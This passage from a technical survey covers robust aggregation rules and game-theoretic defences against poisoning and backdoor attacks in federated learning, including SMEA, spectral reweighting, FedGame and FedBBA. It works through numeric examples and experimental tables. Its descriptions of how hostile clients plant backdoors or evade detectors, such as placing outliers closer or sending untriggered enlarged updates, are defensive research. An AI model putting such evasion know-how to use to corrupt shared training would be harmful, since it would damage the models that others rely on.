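The two rules differ more when there are many clients, because a subset's diameter does not depend on how many of them are at the extremes. Suppose the model has one parameter and there are 100 honest clients, of which 90 send 0, nine send 0.1 and one, with unusual data, sends 10. Ten attackers all send −9.8. The honest subset has a diameter of 10. Replacing the ten honest clients above zero with the ten attackers reduces the diameter to 9.8, so minimum-diameter averaging keeps every attacker. It returns −0.98, whereas the honest average is 0.11.

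SMEA rejects that subset because ten values far from the rest raise its variance to about 8.6, compared with 0.99 for the honest subset. It keeps only one attacker, in place of the client that sent 10, and returns −0.09. Its error is 0.20, compared with 1.09 for minimum-diameter averaging.

The gap between the guarantees of minimum-diameter averaging and SMEA widens with more parameters. Suppose each of 100 honest clients differs from a common value by 10 units, each in a different parameter. Any two of them are then 14.1 units apart, but the variance along any one direction is at most 1 because their differences point in different directions. With ten attackers, minimum-diameter averaging guarantees an error of at most 2.8, and SMEA guarantees at most 0.70.

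SMEA's coefficient κ is O(f/n) provided that n ≥ (2 + η)f for some fixed η > 0, which keeps the number of attackers a fixed margin below half the clients. The term f/(n − 2f) is then at most 1/η, and κ is at most 8(1 + 1/η)² times f/n. Without such a margin, the bound becomes very weak. For 100 clients, κ is 0.56 with 10 attackers, 24 with 40 and about 2,500 with 49.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the coefficients of several standard rules, including Krum, which works like Multi-Krum but keeps only one update. The table applies these formulas, and the one for SMEA, to 100 clients.

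| Rule | κ with 1 attacker | κ with 10 | κ with 40 | Quantity that κ multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMEA | 0.04 | 0.56 | 24 | variance in the worst direction |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 | total variance |
| Geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 | total variance |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 | total variance |

The total variance is the sum of the parameters' variances, so in a model with d parameters it can be up to d times the variance in the worst direction. For a large model, the trimmed mean's guarantee may therefore be far weaker than SMEA's, even though the two look close in the table. The bounds for Krum and the geometric median hardly improve as attackers become rarer, because these rules do not average over most of the clients even when nearly all are honest.

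The coefficient κ for one round also affects the final model. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues analyse gradient descent with a robust rule on smooth losses, which need not be convex. If G² bounds the total variance of the honest gradients, the squared norm of the gradient of the honest clients' loss at the final model is at most 4κG² plus a term inversely proportional to the number of rounds. More training therefore reduces only the second term. No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f), so SMEA is within a constant factor of the best possible when the fraction of attackers is below half by a fixed margin. Boudou and colleagues call it optimal for this reason, and *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also uses it as its example of an optimal rule.

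### A bounded error, but no list of attackers

These theorems apply to the average and don't identify which clients are hostile. In the five-client example, the guarantee holds even though the server discards an honest client and keeps the attacker. If the server banned every client it dropped, it would ban the honest one. The rule also drops f clients in every round, even when nobody is attacking. Boudou and colleagues construct a case in which SMEA drops at least half of the honest clients.

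A bounded error can still be harmful, because the bound grows with the disagreement among the honest clients. If all four honest clients sent 1.0, the server would return 1.0 whatever the attacker did. But suppose they were ten times as far apart as in the example, at −1.45, 0.55, 1.55 and 3.55, with the same average of 1.05. An attacker at −2.45 would cause the server to drop the client at 3.55 and return −0.45. The model would then move in the wrong direction, even though the error would still be within the theorem's bound.

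The guarantee also depends on the value of f the server assumes. Suppose two attackers join the original four honest clients and each send 9, but the server still assumes f = 1. It has to keep five of the six updates, including at least one from an attacker. SMEA keeps one attacker's update and returns 2.64. Minimum-diameter averaging keeps both and returns 4.28, because dropping the client at 0.8 reduces the diameter more than dropping one of two identical attackers.

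### The cost of searching every subset

SMEA computes the largest eigenvalue of a d-by-d matrix for each of the (n choose f) ways to drop f clients from n. Allouah and colleagues gave its worst-case running time as on the order of (n choose f)·d³ and tested the rule only in small-scale experiments.

The number of subsets grows very quickly. The last column assumes a server that checks a million subsets per second.

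| Clients | Assumed hostile | Subsets to check | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | negligible |
| 20 | 5 | 15,504 | 0.02 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | 17 trillion | 200 days |
| 100 | 30 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 900 billion years |

A million subsets per second is also optimistic if the server works with the full matrix. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) trained a small image classifier with 431,080 parameters. The covariance matrix of the clients' updates would have about 186 billion entries and take up more than 700 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The server can instead find the same eigenvalue from the inner products between the updates, which fit in a table with one row and one column per client. Each subset then takes much less work to check, but the number of subsets stays the same.

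Minimum-diameter averaging needs no eigenvalues, but a direct search still checks the same subsets as SMEA. If updates had only one parameter, the server could sort them and check only the f + 1 runs of n − f neighbouring values, but updates with many parameters can't be sorted this way. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020) describes a shortcut for networks without a central server: each honest participant drops the f updates least like its own. This takes time proportional to the number of updates, but it requires a participant that trusts its own data, so a server with no reference data can't use it. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan instead lower the clients' weights step by step, which gives the same guarantee as SMEA up to a constant factor without searching the subsets.

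## Computing client weights as a game against the worst direction

Once the server works with weights instead of subsets, it can treat the choice as a zero-sum game. One player chooses the clients' weights, the other chooses a direction in parameter space, and the payoff is the weighted variance of the updates along that direction. If the server measures this variance around a fixed centre, the game has a saddle point, which the server can approximate in reasonable time.

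### From subsets to weights

The server gives client i a nonnegative weight wᵢ. The weights sum to one, and none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n). The set of all such weights is the capped simplex. With 100 clients, ten of them assumed hostile, the cap is 1/90, so at least 90 clients must have some weight, and the ten hostile clients can hold at most 10/90 of the total, or about 11%. Without the cap, the server could reduce the variance to zero by giving all the weight to one client, possibly a hostile one.

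SMEA's subsets correspond to the corners of the capped simplex, where 90 clients each have weight 1/90 and the rest have none. It also contains every weighted average of those corners, so it is convex, unlike the collection of subsets.

The server then picks a centre μ, which is its current guess at the honest average, and solves

minimise over weights w: max over directions v of Σᵢ wᵢ (v · (xᵢ − μ))²

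Here v is a unit vector, and v · (xᵢ − μ) is how far client i's update lies from the centre along v. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020) call this problem spectral sample reweighing in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*. In their version, the server looks for a good centre as well as good weights.

### A direction as the opponent

With the centre and the direction fixed, the payoff is linear in the weights. It is less convenient in the direction, because a blend of two vectors of length one is usually shorter than one. The solution is the same as in the two-check game, which is to allow mixtures. A density matrix ρ is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to one. It amounts to a list of perpendicular directions with a probability for each. The payoff becomes

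Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ ρ (xᵢ − μ)

which is linear in w and also linear in ρ. Both sets of choices are convex and compact, so Sion's theorem applies and the order of moves no longer matters. The mixtures do not change the original problem. For any given weights, an average over several directions cannot exceed the variance in the worst one, so the maximum is still the largest eigenvalue.

Neither side of this game is the attacker. Every update has already arrived when the game begins, and the server computes both sides' moves. The direction serves as a check on those updates, and the check works because hostile clients cannot move the average far without increasing the variance. Suppose they hold a share τ of the weight and pull the weighted average a distance Δ away from the honest clients' weighted average. The variance along that line is then at least Δ²(1 − τ)/τ. Under the cap, τ is at most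 ε/(1 − ε), which gives

Δ ≤ √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) · √(largest variance)

Ten hostile clients out of 100 can shift the average by at most 0.35 times the square root of the largest variance in any direction. If the server finds weights that keep the variance small in every direction, the weighted average must therefore be close to the honest clients' average.

The argument requires no assumption about the attacker's goals, so it holds equally for an attacker who wants to stall training, one who wants to plant a backdoor, and a machine that sends random numbers. Unlike games in which the attacker is the second player, this one does not need a payoff for each attack. However, the argument limits only how far the average moves, and the direction with the most variance may not be the one in which a shift harms the model most.

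### One iteration with five clients

Suppose a model has two parameters, and four honest clients send (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), whose average is (1, 1). A hostile client sends (4, 5). The plain average of all five is (1.6, 1.8), a distance of 1 from the honest average. The server assumes that one client in five is hostile, so the cap is 1/4. It uses the median of each parameter, (1, 1), as its centre.

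All weights start at 1/5. One iteration has three steps:

1. The server finds the direction with the largest variance. Here it is (0.6, 0.8), which points from the centre towards the hostile update, and the variance along it is 5.4.
2. It gives each client a score equal to the squared distance of its update from the centre along that direction.
3. It multiplies each weight by 1 minus a small constant times the score, here 1/50. It then rescales the weights to sum to one, reducing any that exceed the cap.

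| Client | Update | Difference from centre | Score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.36 | 0.223 |
| Honest | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.36 | 0.223 |
| Honest | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.64 | 0.221 |
| Honest | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.64 | 0.221 |
| Hostile | (4, 5) | (3, 4) | 25 | 0.112 |

The weighted average is now (1.34, 1.45), and its error has fallen from 1 to 0.56. The variance along (0.6, 0.8) has fallen from 5.4 to 3.2. That direction is still the worst, so the next three iterations reduce the hostile client's weight to 0.060, 0.031 and 0.016. In the fifth iteration, two honest clients reach the cap. At the saddle point, each honest client has a weight of 1/4, the hostile client has none, and the largest variance is 0.5.

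This way of adjusting weights is known as multiplicative weights. Zhang and Singer (2026), in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting*, also use a multiplicative rule for the direction. They keep a mixture of directions and gradually shift it towards those that have had a high variance so far, instead of switching to the worst direction at once. With the largest step their theorem allows, the mixture after one round of this example would put 52% on (0.6, 0.8) and 48% on the perpendicular direction.

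### Why averaging the rounds works

In the example the weights settle down by themselves, but in general the two sides can keep reacting to each other, as they did in the two-check game when neither side randomised. The usual remedy is to average the moves over all the rounds. Abernethy, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games*, set out the reason in terms of regret, which is how much worse a player did over all the rounds than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. If both players' average regret is small, then their average moves are close to a saddle point:

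worst variance under the average weights
= average payoff + direction player's average regret
= lowest variance possible against the average mixture + both average regrets
≤ value of the game + both average regrets

Standard methods have a total regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, so the average regret shrinks like 1/√T. For their own method, Zhang and Singer prove that the worst variance exceeds the minimum for that centre by at most

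4ν (√(log(1/(1 − ε))/T) + √(log p/T))

where p is the number of parameters and ν is the squared distance between the two updates that are furthest apart. The number of parameters matters little. Going from 10 parameters to the 431,080 of the image classifier in the previous section raises √(log p) only from 1.5 to 3.6.

The factor ν is a bigger problem because a hostile client can increase it by sending a distant update. In the five-client example, ν is 34, and the bound would require about 126,000 rounds to guarantee a worst variance within 0.5 of the minimum. The hand calculation came close in five rounds, so the bound can be very pessimistic. Hopkins and colleagues remove distant updates before the game starts.

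### When the centre moves with the weights

The example used the median as a convenient centre, but the theory concerns the variance around the weighted average. That average changes with the weights, so the problem is no longer convex. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) point out in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* that with one parameter the variance is a concave function of the weights, so minimising it can lead to a poor local minimum.

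Suppose three clients send 0, 1 and 100, the last is hostile, and no weight may exceed 1/2. The variance is lowest, at 0.25, when the clients at 0 and 1 each get half the weight. If the server instead reaches equal weights on the clients at 1 and 100, the variance is 2,450, but moving a small amount of weight from either one to the client at 0 increases it. A method that reduces the variance only in small steps would therefore stay there and return a mean of 50.5. The attacker could make this mean arbitrarily large by sending a larger number.

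Zhu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when fewer than a third of the clients are hostile. For a hostile fraction ε below that threshold, the worst variance at any point where small steps stop helping is at most ((1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε))² times the true minimum. This factor is 1.7 when 10% of clients are hostile, 4 when 20% are and 49 when 30% are. They also showed that the factor cannot be improved, and that no bound exists when a third or more of the clients are hostile.

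The result covers every starting point, but a server can choose where to start. With equal weights for all three clients, the average is 33.7 and the client at 100 has by far the highest score, so the server reduces that client's weight first. Zhu and colleagues used this to analyse filtering, an older method that recomputes the average and the worst direction at each iteration, then takes the largest step it can, which reduces at least one client's weight to zero. A filter started from equal weights works for any hostile share below half and finishes in a number of iterations proportional to εn. In the five-client example, it would remove the hostile client in the first iteration and return about (1.04, 1.06).

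Filtering comes fairly close to SMEA's guarantee without searching any subsets. With ten hostile clients out of 100, the results of Zhu and colleagues limit the filter's error to 0.95 times the square root of the honest spread, compared with 0.75 for SMEA. With 40 hostile clients, the limits are 9.2 and 4.9. But the filter stops when the worst variance falls below a threshold, and to set that threshold the server has to know roughly how large the honest spread is, which SMEA does not require.

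Hopkins and colleagues keep the weights inside the capped simplex but also recompute the centre in every round, and they return the weights from the best round instead of the average. For hostile shares of up to 10%, they prove that the worst variance is at most 60 times the smallest achievable with any weights and any centre. The factor of 60 is large, but it does not depend on the number of parameters. When the server estimates the mean of a distribution whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of the order of σ√ε, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This result needs roughly d·log d/ε samples for d parameters, many more than the number of clients in most training runs. The guarantee relative to the honest clients' average does not require this many samples.

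Their method takes roughly nd² time, ignoring logarithmic factors. A version that uses mixtures of directions takes about nd, which is little more than the time needed to read the updates.

### Moving the centre in stages

Zhang and Singer keep the game convex by fixing the centre while they solve it. They start with the centre at the geometric median, solve the game approximately, move the centre to the resulting weighted average, and repeat.

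To see why the centre improves, let e be its distance from the true mean. Equal weights on the honest gradients are always a permitted choice, and their variance around the centre is at most about the honest spread plus e². The solution of the game can't be worse than that. By the earlier inequality, the new average is therefore off by at most √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) times the square root of this amount. Zhang and Singer's theorem states this as

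new error ≤ √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) · old error + R

where R depends mainly on the honest spread, with smaller terms for sampling noise and for solving the game only approximately. Each stage shrinks the old error only if the factor is below one, which requires ε < 1 − 2ε, or ε < 1/3. The factor is 0.35 at 10% contamination, 0.58 at 20% and 0.87 at 30%. The errors settle at no more than R/(1 − factor), so the final guarantee also weakens quickly as ε approaches a third.

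The threshold reflects a real weakness, as the three clients at 0, 1 and 100 show. If the centre is at 50.5, the clients at 1 and 100 are both slightly nearer to it than the client at 0, so the game gives those two all the weight and the centre stays at 50.5. Starting at the median, 1, avoids this because the first stage then selects the clients at 0 and 1.

Zhang and Singer tested the method on 600 synthetic gradients with ten parameters each, replacing up to 40% of them with outliers. The weighted average was never more than 0.0001 further from the true mean than the average of the honest gradients alone, even when the share of outliers exceeded the theoretical limit of a third. However, the outliers formed a tight group 8 units away, in a direction where the honest gradients had a standard deviation of only about 0.37. Outliers this far away are easy to find, and an attacker who knew the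 method would place them closer.

In the same experiments, when 10% of the gradients were outliers but the server assumed ε was 5%, the error rose from 0.086 to 0.42. As with SMEA, assuming too few outliers forces the method to keep some of them, and here they together received at least 5.3% of the total weight. Assuming too many did little harm, and the error stayed below 0.09 for assumed values of ε up to 20%.

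In a harder test, Zhang and Singer used the weights to fit a mixture of two bell curves to contaminated data. The relative error in the estimated covariances fell from 38.5 to 2.5, still far above the 0.2 on clean data.

### From observations to clients

Zhang and Singer's paper concerns ordinary statistical estimation, where each gradient comes from one observation rather than one client. The game carries over directly because the regret bound applies to any list of vectors. But they had 60 times as many gradients as parameters, whereas a training run may have thousands of times as many parameters as clients. As with SMEA's covariance matrix, the server can avoid building a huge density matrix, here by considering only directions that the updates span.

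The assumption about the honest gradients is harder to transfer. It requires their average to barely change when their weights change a little. This is plausible for many observations from one distribution, but clients with very different data may not satisfy it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, apply both filtering and the capped-simplex method to federated learning. They assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the loss is strongly convex. The table gives their bounds, without constants and logarithms, on the distance between the trained model and the best one, for n clients with s examples each and a model with d parameters.

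| Rule | Error | Hostile share at which it fails | Server's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean of each parameter | √(εd/s + d²/(ns)) | 1/2 | nd |
| Filtering | √(ε/s + d²/(ns)) | 1/2 | εn²d³ |
| Capped-simplex weights | √(ε/s + d²/(ns)) | 1/3 | (n + d³)d |
| Either method after grouping clients | √(ε/s + d/(ns)) | not established | same as without grouping |
| Best possible | √(ε/s + d/(ns)) | 1/2 | |

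The first term in each error is the effect of the attackers. The median and trimmed mean have an extra factor of d there, so for the 431,080-parameter classifier their bound on this part of the error is about 650 times larger. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which remains even when nobody attacks. The server reduces it by first averaging the updates within random groups of clients, but in a big model it can still be larger than the first term. With 100 clients, 600 examples each and 10% contamination, d/(ns) is about 7, while ε/s is below 0.001. The advantage over the median is therefore clearest when the model is small relative to the total data.

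The operation counts in the table would also rule out large models, since d³ is about 8 × 10¹⁶ for the classifier. According to the paper, faster solvers reduce the count to about nd, the same as for the median, without worsening the error bound. In experiments with five attacks on two datasets, the paper's methods were compared with six other defences and were the best or close to the best under every attack.

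Other work drops the assumption that all clients have similar data. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) applies a filter of this kind to the clients' gradients. It assumes a limit on how far the gradients differ from one another, but makes no assumption about how the data arose. The method tolerates up to a quarter of clients being hostile. The paper also analyses a version in which each client saves bandwidth by sending only a random selection of its gradient's entries. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) extends the analysis to clients that take several training steps before sending an update, as is standard in federated learning, and covers both strongly convex and non-convex losses.

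## Games between the server and the attacker

The game over weights and directions limits how far hostile clients can move the average, but a backdoor may need only a small shift in the right parameters. Other defences therefore make the attacker the second player. These defences assume particular attacks and payoffs, and their guarantees depend on how closely those match a real attacker's.

### Testing each client's model for a backdoor

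Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, set up a game of this kind for backdoor attacks. The attacker controls some of the clients and chooses a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, and a target class. For each hostile client it also chooses a poisoning ratio, which is the number of triggered and relabelled examples it adds, as a share of the client's own examples. The server chooses a guess at the trigger and the target class. It puts the guessed trigger on clean images of its own, runs each client's model on them and gives the client a score:

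score = 1 − share of the images that the client's model puts in the guessed class

The server then uses the scores as weights in the average. Suppose six of ten clients are hostile, and their models put 95% of the triggered images in the guessed class, while the honest models put 10% of them there. Each hostile client scores 0.05 and each honest client scores 0.9, so the hostile clients' share of the total weight falls from 60% to about 8%.

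The server wants low scores for hostile clients and high scores for honest ones, and the attacker wants the opposite. Jia and colleagues write the game as

minimise over the server's guess: max over the attacker's choices of (hostile clients' scores − honest clients' scores + c · poisoning ratios)

Each term is a sum over clients, and c sets how much the attacker values heavier poisoning. The server can't solve this directly because it doesn't know which clients are hostile. Instead, it averages all the updates with equal weights, which produces a model that probably contains the backdoor. It then applies Neural Cleanse, an existing method for recovering a trigger from a model, and uses the result as its guess. The attacker can't see the guess, so it sets aside a tenth of its data, uses its own trigger to estimate its score on that data, and tries poisoning ratios in steps of 0.1.

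The formula puts the server first, and Jia and colleagues describe the game as a zero-sum Stackelberg game, which is another name for a leader–follower game. In the algorithm, however, the server makes its guess after the updates have arrived, so it has the advantage of moving second. Neither side's procedure computes a saddle point, and the guarantee comes from a separate theorem. This compares the model trained under attack with the model that FedGame would have trained if nobody had attacked. Its main assumptions are these:

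- The loss is strongly convex with constant μ, and its gradient changes smoothly.
- No gradient is longer than M.
- Each client's share of the total weight under attack is between 1 − r and 1 + r times its share without an attack, where r is the sum of the hostile clients' poisoning ratios.

If the learning rate is also small enough, the distance between the two models stays below a bound that approaches zero as the poisoning ratios approach zero.

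The third assumption conflicts with the purpose of the defence. When FedGame works well, the hostile clients' weights drop almost to zero, which the assumption allows only if r is close to 1 or larger. The bound is then useless, because it is always at least 2rM/μ and the first two assumptions already imply that no two models can be more than 2M/μ apart. The theorem is therefore informative only about light poisoning that barely changes the scores, and the evidence for FedGame against heavier attacks comes from experiments.

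Those experiments used ten clients, six of them hostile. In the scaling attack, hostile clients enlarge their backdoored updates. In the distributed attack, they divide the trigger into pieces and each trains on one piece. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and clients' data | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FedGame, similar server images | FedGame, unrelated server images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
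| Scaling, even data | 99.8% | 99.5% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| Scaling, uneven data | 99.9% | 99.8% | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| Distributed, even data | 93.4% | 66.6% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Distributed, uneven data | 95.0% | 74.4% | 10.6% | 10.7% |

Even an unattacked model gives the attacker's answer on 8% to 10% of triggered images, so FedGame removed almost all of the backdoor's effect. FLTrust, which had kept attack success to 3% or less in its own tests with 20% of clients hostile, failed here, where 60% were hostile. In the last column's runs, the server's images were traffic signs, which are not among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. FedGame's score also does not use the images' labels, so in practice it requires less of the server's data than FLTrust does.

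On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, accuracy under the scaling attack was 74.8%, compared with 81.1% for plain averaging without an attack. Part of that loss is probably unavoidable because six of the ten clients no longer contribute. On MNIST, FedGame kept attack success below 11% even with eight hostile clients.

Jia and colleagues also let the attacker adapt. An attacker that optimised the pattern of its trigger reached 12.4% attack success, and one that replaced clean examples instead of adding to them reached 10.7% on CIFAR-10. Attack success was 13.2% when the server spent only a fifth of the usual effort on recovering the trigger. But all of these attackers plant a trigger that the server can look for. A hostile client that sends a reversed or enlarged update without a trigger could get a high score, and the score does not limit the size of its update.

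### One number for each side

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called FedBBA, which has a simpler game. Two of its authors, Omar Abdel Wahab and Anderson Avila, had proposed a "max-min security game" against coordinated backdoor attacks in 2023. According to Wehbi and colleagues, that game weights clients by trust and data quality, but its computing cost limits its use. (A server that maximises its smallest possible payoff is also minimising its largest possible loss, so the name "max–min" need not mean a different kind of game.)

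In FedBBA, the server chooses a sensitivity λ, and the attacker chooses ρ, the share of a hostile client's examples that carry the trigger. The client's weight is proportional to R + θ − λρ, where R is its reputation from earlier rounds and θ is a constant. The model takes the damage to be the weight multiplied by ρ. If the total of all the clients' weights is treated as a constant, the attacker's payoff from one client is proportional to

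(R + θ)ρ − λρ²

More poisoning strengthens the backdoor but lowers the client's weight. The payoff is highest at ρ = (R + θ)/2λ, and ρ can't be more than 1, so the attacker's best response is

ρ* = min{(R + θ)/2λ, 1}

Suppose R and θ are both 0.5, so the payoff is ρ − λρ². At λ = 0.5, the attacker's best response is to poison all the data, for a payoff of 0.5. At λ = 1, it is to poison half the data, for a payoff of 0.25. Treating the total weight as a constant introduces little error here. If 30% of the clients are hostile and all clients have the same reputation, the exact best response at λ = 1 is to poison 54% of the data.

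The server's side of the game is less satisfactory. For any ρ above zero, a larger λ always lowers the payoff, so the server should choose the largest λ available whatever the attacker does. Wehbi and colleagues use Sion's theorem to prove that the simplified game has a saddle point, but the theorem isn't needed, because the saddle point is simply the largest λ and the attacker's best response to it. They set the maximum λ at 1. If they had set it at 10, the server would have chosen 10 and the attacker would have poisoned only 5% of its data.

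This happens because the payoff omits the cost of penalising honest clients. An honest client has ρ = 0, so its modelled weight before normalisation is R + θ for every λ. In practice, a more sensitive detector will also penalise more honest clients whose data are unusual. Wehbi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest tuning the maximum λ to allow for it, so the main trade-off is settled outside the game.

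To see how much the omission matters, suppose that penalising honest clients costs 0.5λ, in the same units as the attacker's payoff. The server now wants to minimise the sum of the two:

| λ | Attacker's best ρ | Attacker's payoff | Cost to honest clients | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

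For λ of at least 0.5, the attacker's payoff is 1/(4λ). Adding the server's cost of 0.5λ gives a total of 1/(4λ) + 0.5λ, which is smallest at λ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The cost of 0.5λ is only an illustration, but the result is sensitive to it. If the cost were 0.25λ, the server would go back to λ = 1, and if it were anything above λ, the server's best choice would be to penalise no one.

*FedStrategist* (2025), which trains an agent to pick the aggregation rule during training, includes a cost parameter. Under a stealthy attack, changing this parameter moved the agent from rules close to plain averaging to more conservative ones.

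Reputation also affects the result. At λ = 1, a hostile client with the highest possible reputation, R = 1, does best by poisoning 75% of its data, and its payoff is 0.56 instead of 0.25. The payoff covers a single round, so the attacker in the model ignores any later loss of reputation.

### The modelled score and the one in use

A server can't compute θ − λρ because it doesn't know ρ. In the implemented version of FedBBA, the server searches for a line through parameter space along which the updates' kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) is extreme. It scores each update by its position along that line, clusters the scores and lowers the reputation of clients that look anomalous. The published algorithm refers to the game's formula for the clients' weights, which contains λ, but neither the search nor the clustering uses λ. Solving the game therefore doesn't determine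 which clients the detector flags.

Kurtosis also behaves differently from the modelled score. Suppose the honest updates all sit at one point on the line and the hostile ones at another. The kurtosis is 18 if 5% of the clients are hostile and 1.8 if 30% are, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Searching for high kurtosis could therefore miss a large group of attackers, while searching for low kurtosis could miss a small one. Wehbi and colleagues explain their method in terms of high kurtosis, although the algorithm can search for either.

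The tests of FedBBA used 300 clients with uneven data, and the server drew 40 of them at random in each round. Up to 30% of the participants were hostile. The task was to recognise traffic signs from two datasets, GTSRB (German) and BTSC (Belgian). The table gives attack success rates after 100 rounds for FedBBA and two other defences, RDFL and RoPE. RDFL clusters the updates, then clips them and adds noise. RoPE looks for anomalies along the directions in which the updates vary most.

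| Attack | Dataset | FedBBA | RDFL | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, one wrong answer | GTSRB | 10.8% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
| | BTSC | 1.1% | 53.5% | 56.7% |
| One trigger at several strengths, each with its own wrong answer | GTSRB | 5.8% | 67.0% | 76.4% |
| | BTSC | 4.9% | 56.1% | 49.0% |
| Several triggers that work only together | GTSRB | 11.0% | 75.6% | 59.8% |
| | BTSC | 1.8% | 31.9% | 23.8% |

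With FedBBA, backdoor attacks succeeded 1.1% to 11% of the time, compared with 24% to 76% for rival defences and 100% without a defence. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between about 95% and 98%, so the attacks did not fail because the model had stopped learning.

A second experiment makes these results look less reliable. A client's reputation gives weight α to its past behaviour and 1 − α to the variation in its gradients. Wehbi and colleagues tried nine values of α on GTSRB, and attack success ranged from 16% to 45% with no clear pattern. It was 16% at α = 0.5, 41% at 0.7, 21% at 0.8 and 45% at 0.9. Chance may explain much of the difference between settings. They chose α = 0.5 because it gave the best result, and the worst settings were no better than RDFL against the single-trigger attack.

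The attackers in these tests took their poisoning ratios from the game's formula, so they optimised against the modelled score. The results don't show what an attacker could do by optimising against the kurtosis search and the clustering.

### Committing before the attacker moves

A leader–follower game is a natural model for a defence whose code is public. In the two-check game, the server neither gained nor lost by publishing its odds. A server can gain by committing first if attacking and defending take resources, because it may deter the attack altogether.

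*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* gives payoffs for a game between the server and an attacker. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time against an undefended server and 20% of the time against a defended one. A successful attack adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and subtracts 1 from the server's. Attacking subtracts 0.5 from the attacker's payoff, and defending subtracts 0.3 from the server's. The attacker then gains 0.3 on average by attacking an undefended server and loses 0.3 by attacking a defended one.

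The paper studies the case in which the server and the attacker choose at the same time. The equilibrium is mixed whenever the attacker gains by attacking an undefended server but not a defended one, and the burden of defending is smaller than the damage it prevents. With these numbers, the attacker attacks half the time, the server defends half the time, and the server loses 0.4 on average.

With the same payoffs, the server does better if it can commit to a strategy first. If it promises always to defend, attacking becomes unprofitable and the server loses only the 0.3 that the defence takes. It does better still by promising to defend at random slightly more than half the time and keeping each draw secret. The attacker still loses on average by attacking, and the server's average loss falls to about 0.15. However, the attacker has to believe the promise. Once the attacks stop, the server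 could reduce its loss by secretly dropping the defence, so it needs some way to bind itself.

### Training a defence against simulated attackers

Real training lasts for hundreds of rounds, and the server does not know what kind of attacker it faces. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, model this as a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, an approach that began with *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023). The three adjectives describe three features:

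- The game is Markov because it moves from state to state. The state is the current global model, and the next one depends only on that model and on what the two sides do in the round.
- It is a Stackelberg game because the server commits to a policy for choosing its defences, and the attacker plays the best response to it.
- It is Bayesian because the server has only a probability for each type of attacker. A type covers the attacker's aim, its method and details such as the trigger.

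The standard solution is the policy that gives the server the highest average reward over the attacker types, when each type responds as well as it can. Li and colleagues instead have the server commit to a starting policy and a way of adapting it. They judge a policy by its performance after the server has adapted it with data from the actual run.

This approach takes the worst case within each type but averages across types, so it can lead to a different choice from full minimax. Suppose two types are equally likely. One policy loses 1 to the first type and 9 to the second, and another loses 6 to both. The first policy has the lower average loss, 5 against 6, but minimax would choose the second.

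The method has two stages. Before real training begins, the server builds a simulation of the whole system. It starts with 100 or 200 real images and uses a generative model to produce enough data for the simulated clients. It then trains its policy against attackers that use reinforcement learning, which means they try out attacks and repeat those that do the most harm. The policy controls only three numbers, which set the strength of the aggregation rule and of a clean-up step applied to the finished model. In the second stage, the server keeps adjusting the policy during the first 50 to 100 rounds of real training. It can't observe its true reward, so it estimates it from the generated data and simulated triggers.

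Li and colleagues prove that the first stage converges to an approximate equilibrium, at which neither side can gain more than a small tolerance by changing its policy slightly. The number of iterations grows with 1/tolerance² and the number of samples per iteration with 1/tolerance⁴, so halving the tolerance takes about 64 times as many samples in total. The result covers only small changes, so a very different policy might still be better.

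The proof also assumes that one side's gain is always a fixed multiple of the other's loss. This holds for an attacker that wants to make the model inaccurate, but generally not for a backdoor attacker, because the server's reward in this game depends on the model's loss on clean data, which a backdoor need not raise. Li and colleagues note that the proof's assumption about the shape of the reward function has empirical support but no theoretical justification.

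Most of the experiments had 100 clients, 5 to 20 of them hostile. The first version of the defence trained only against attackers with fixed methods. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against simultaneous untargeted and backdoor attacks, where accuracy was 69.5% and attack success was 0.3%. FLTrust had similar accuracy but an attack success rate of 100%, which fell to 2.7% with an added clean-up step. Against a harder mixture that included the distributed backdoor attack, the defence had 69.3% accuracy and 21.4% attack success, compared with 60.3% and 84.2% for FLTrust with the clean-up step. However, the defence had trained against every attack in this comparison.

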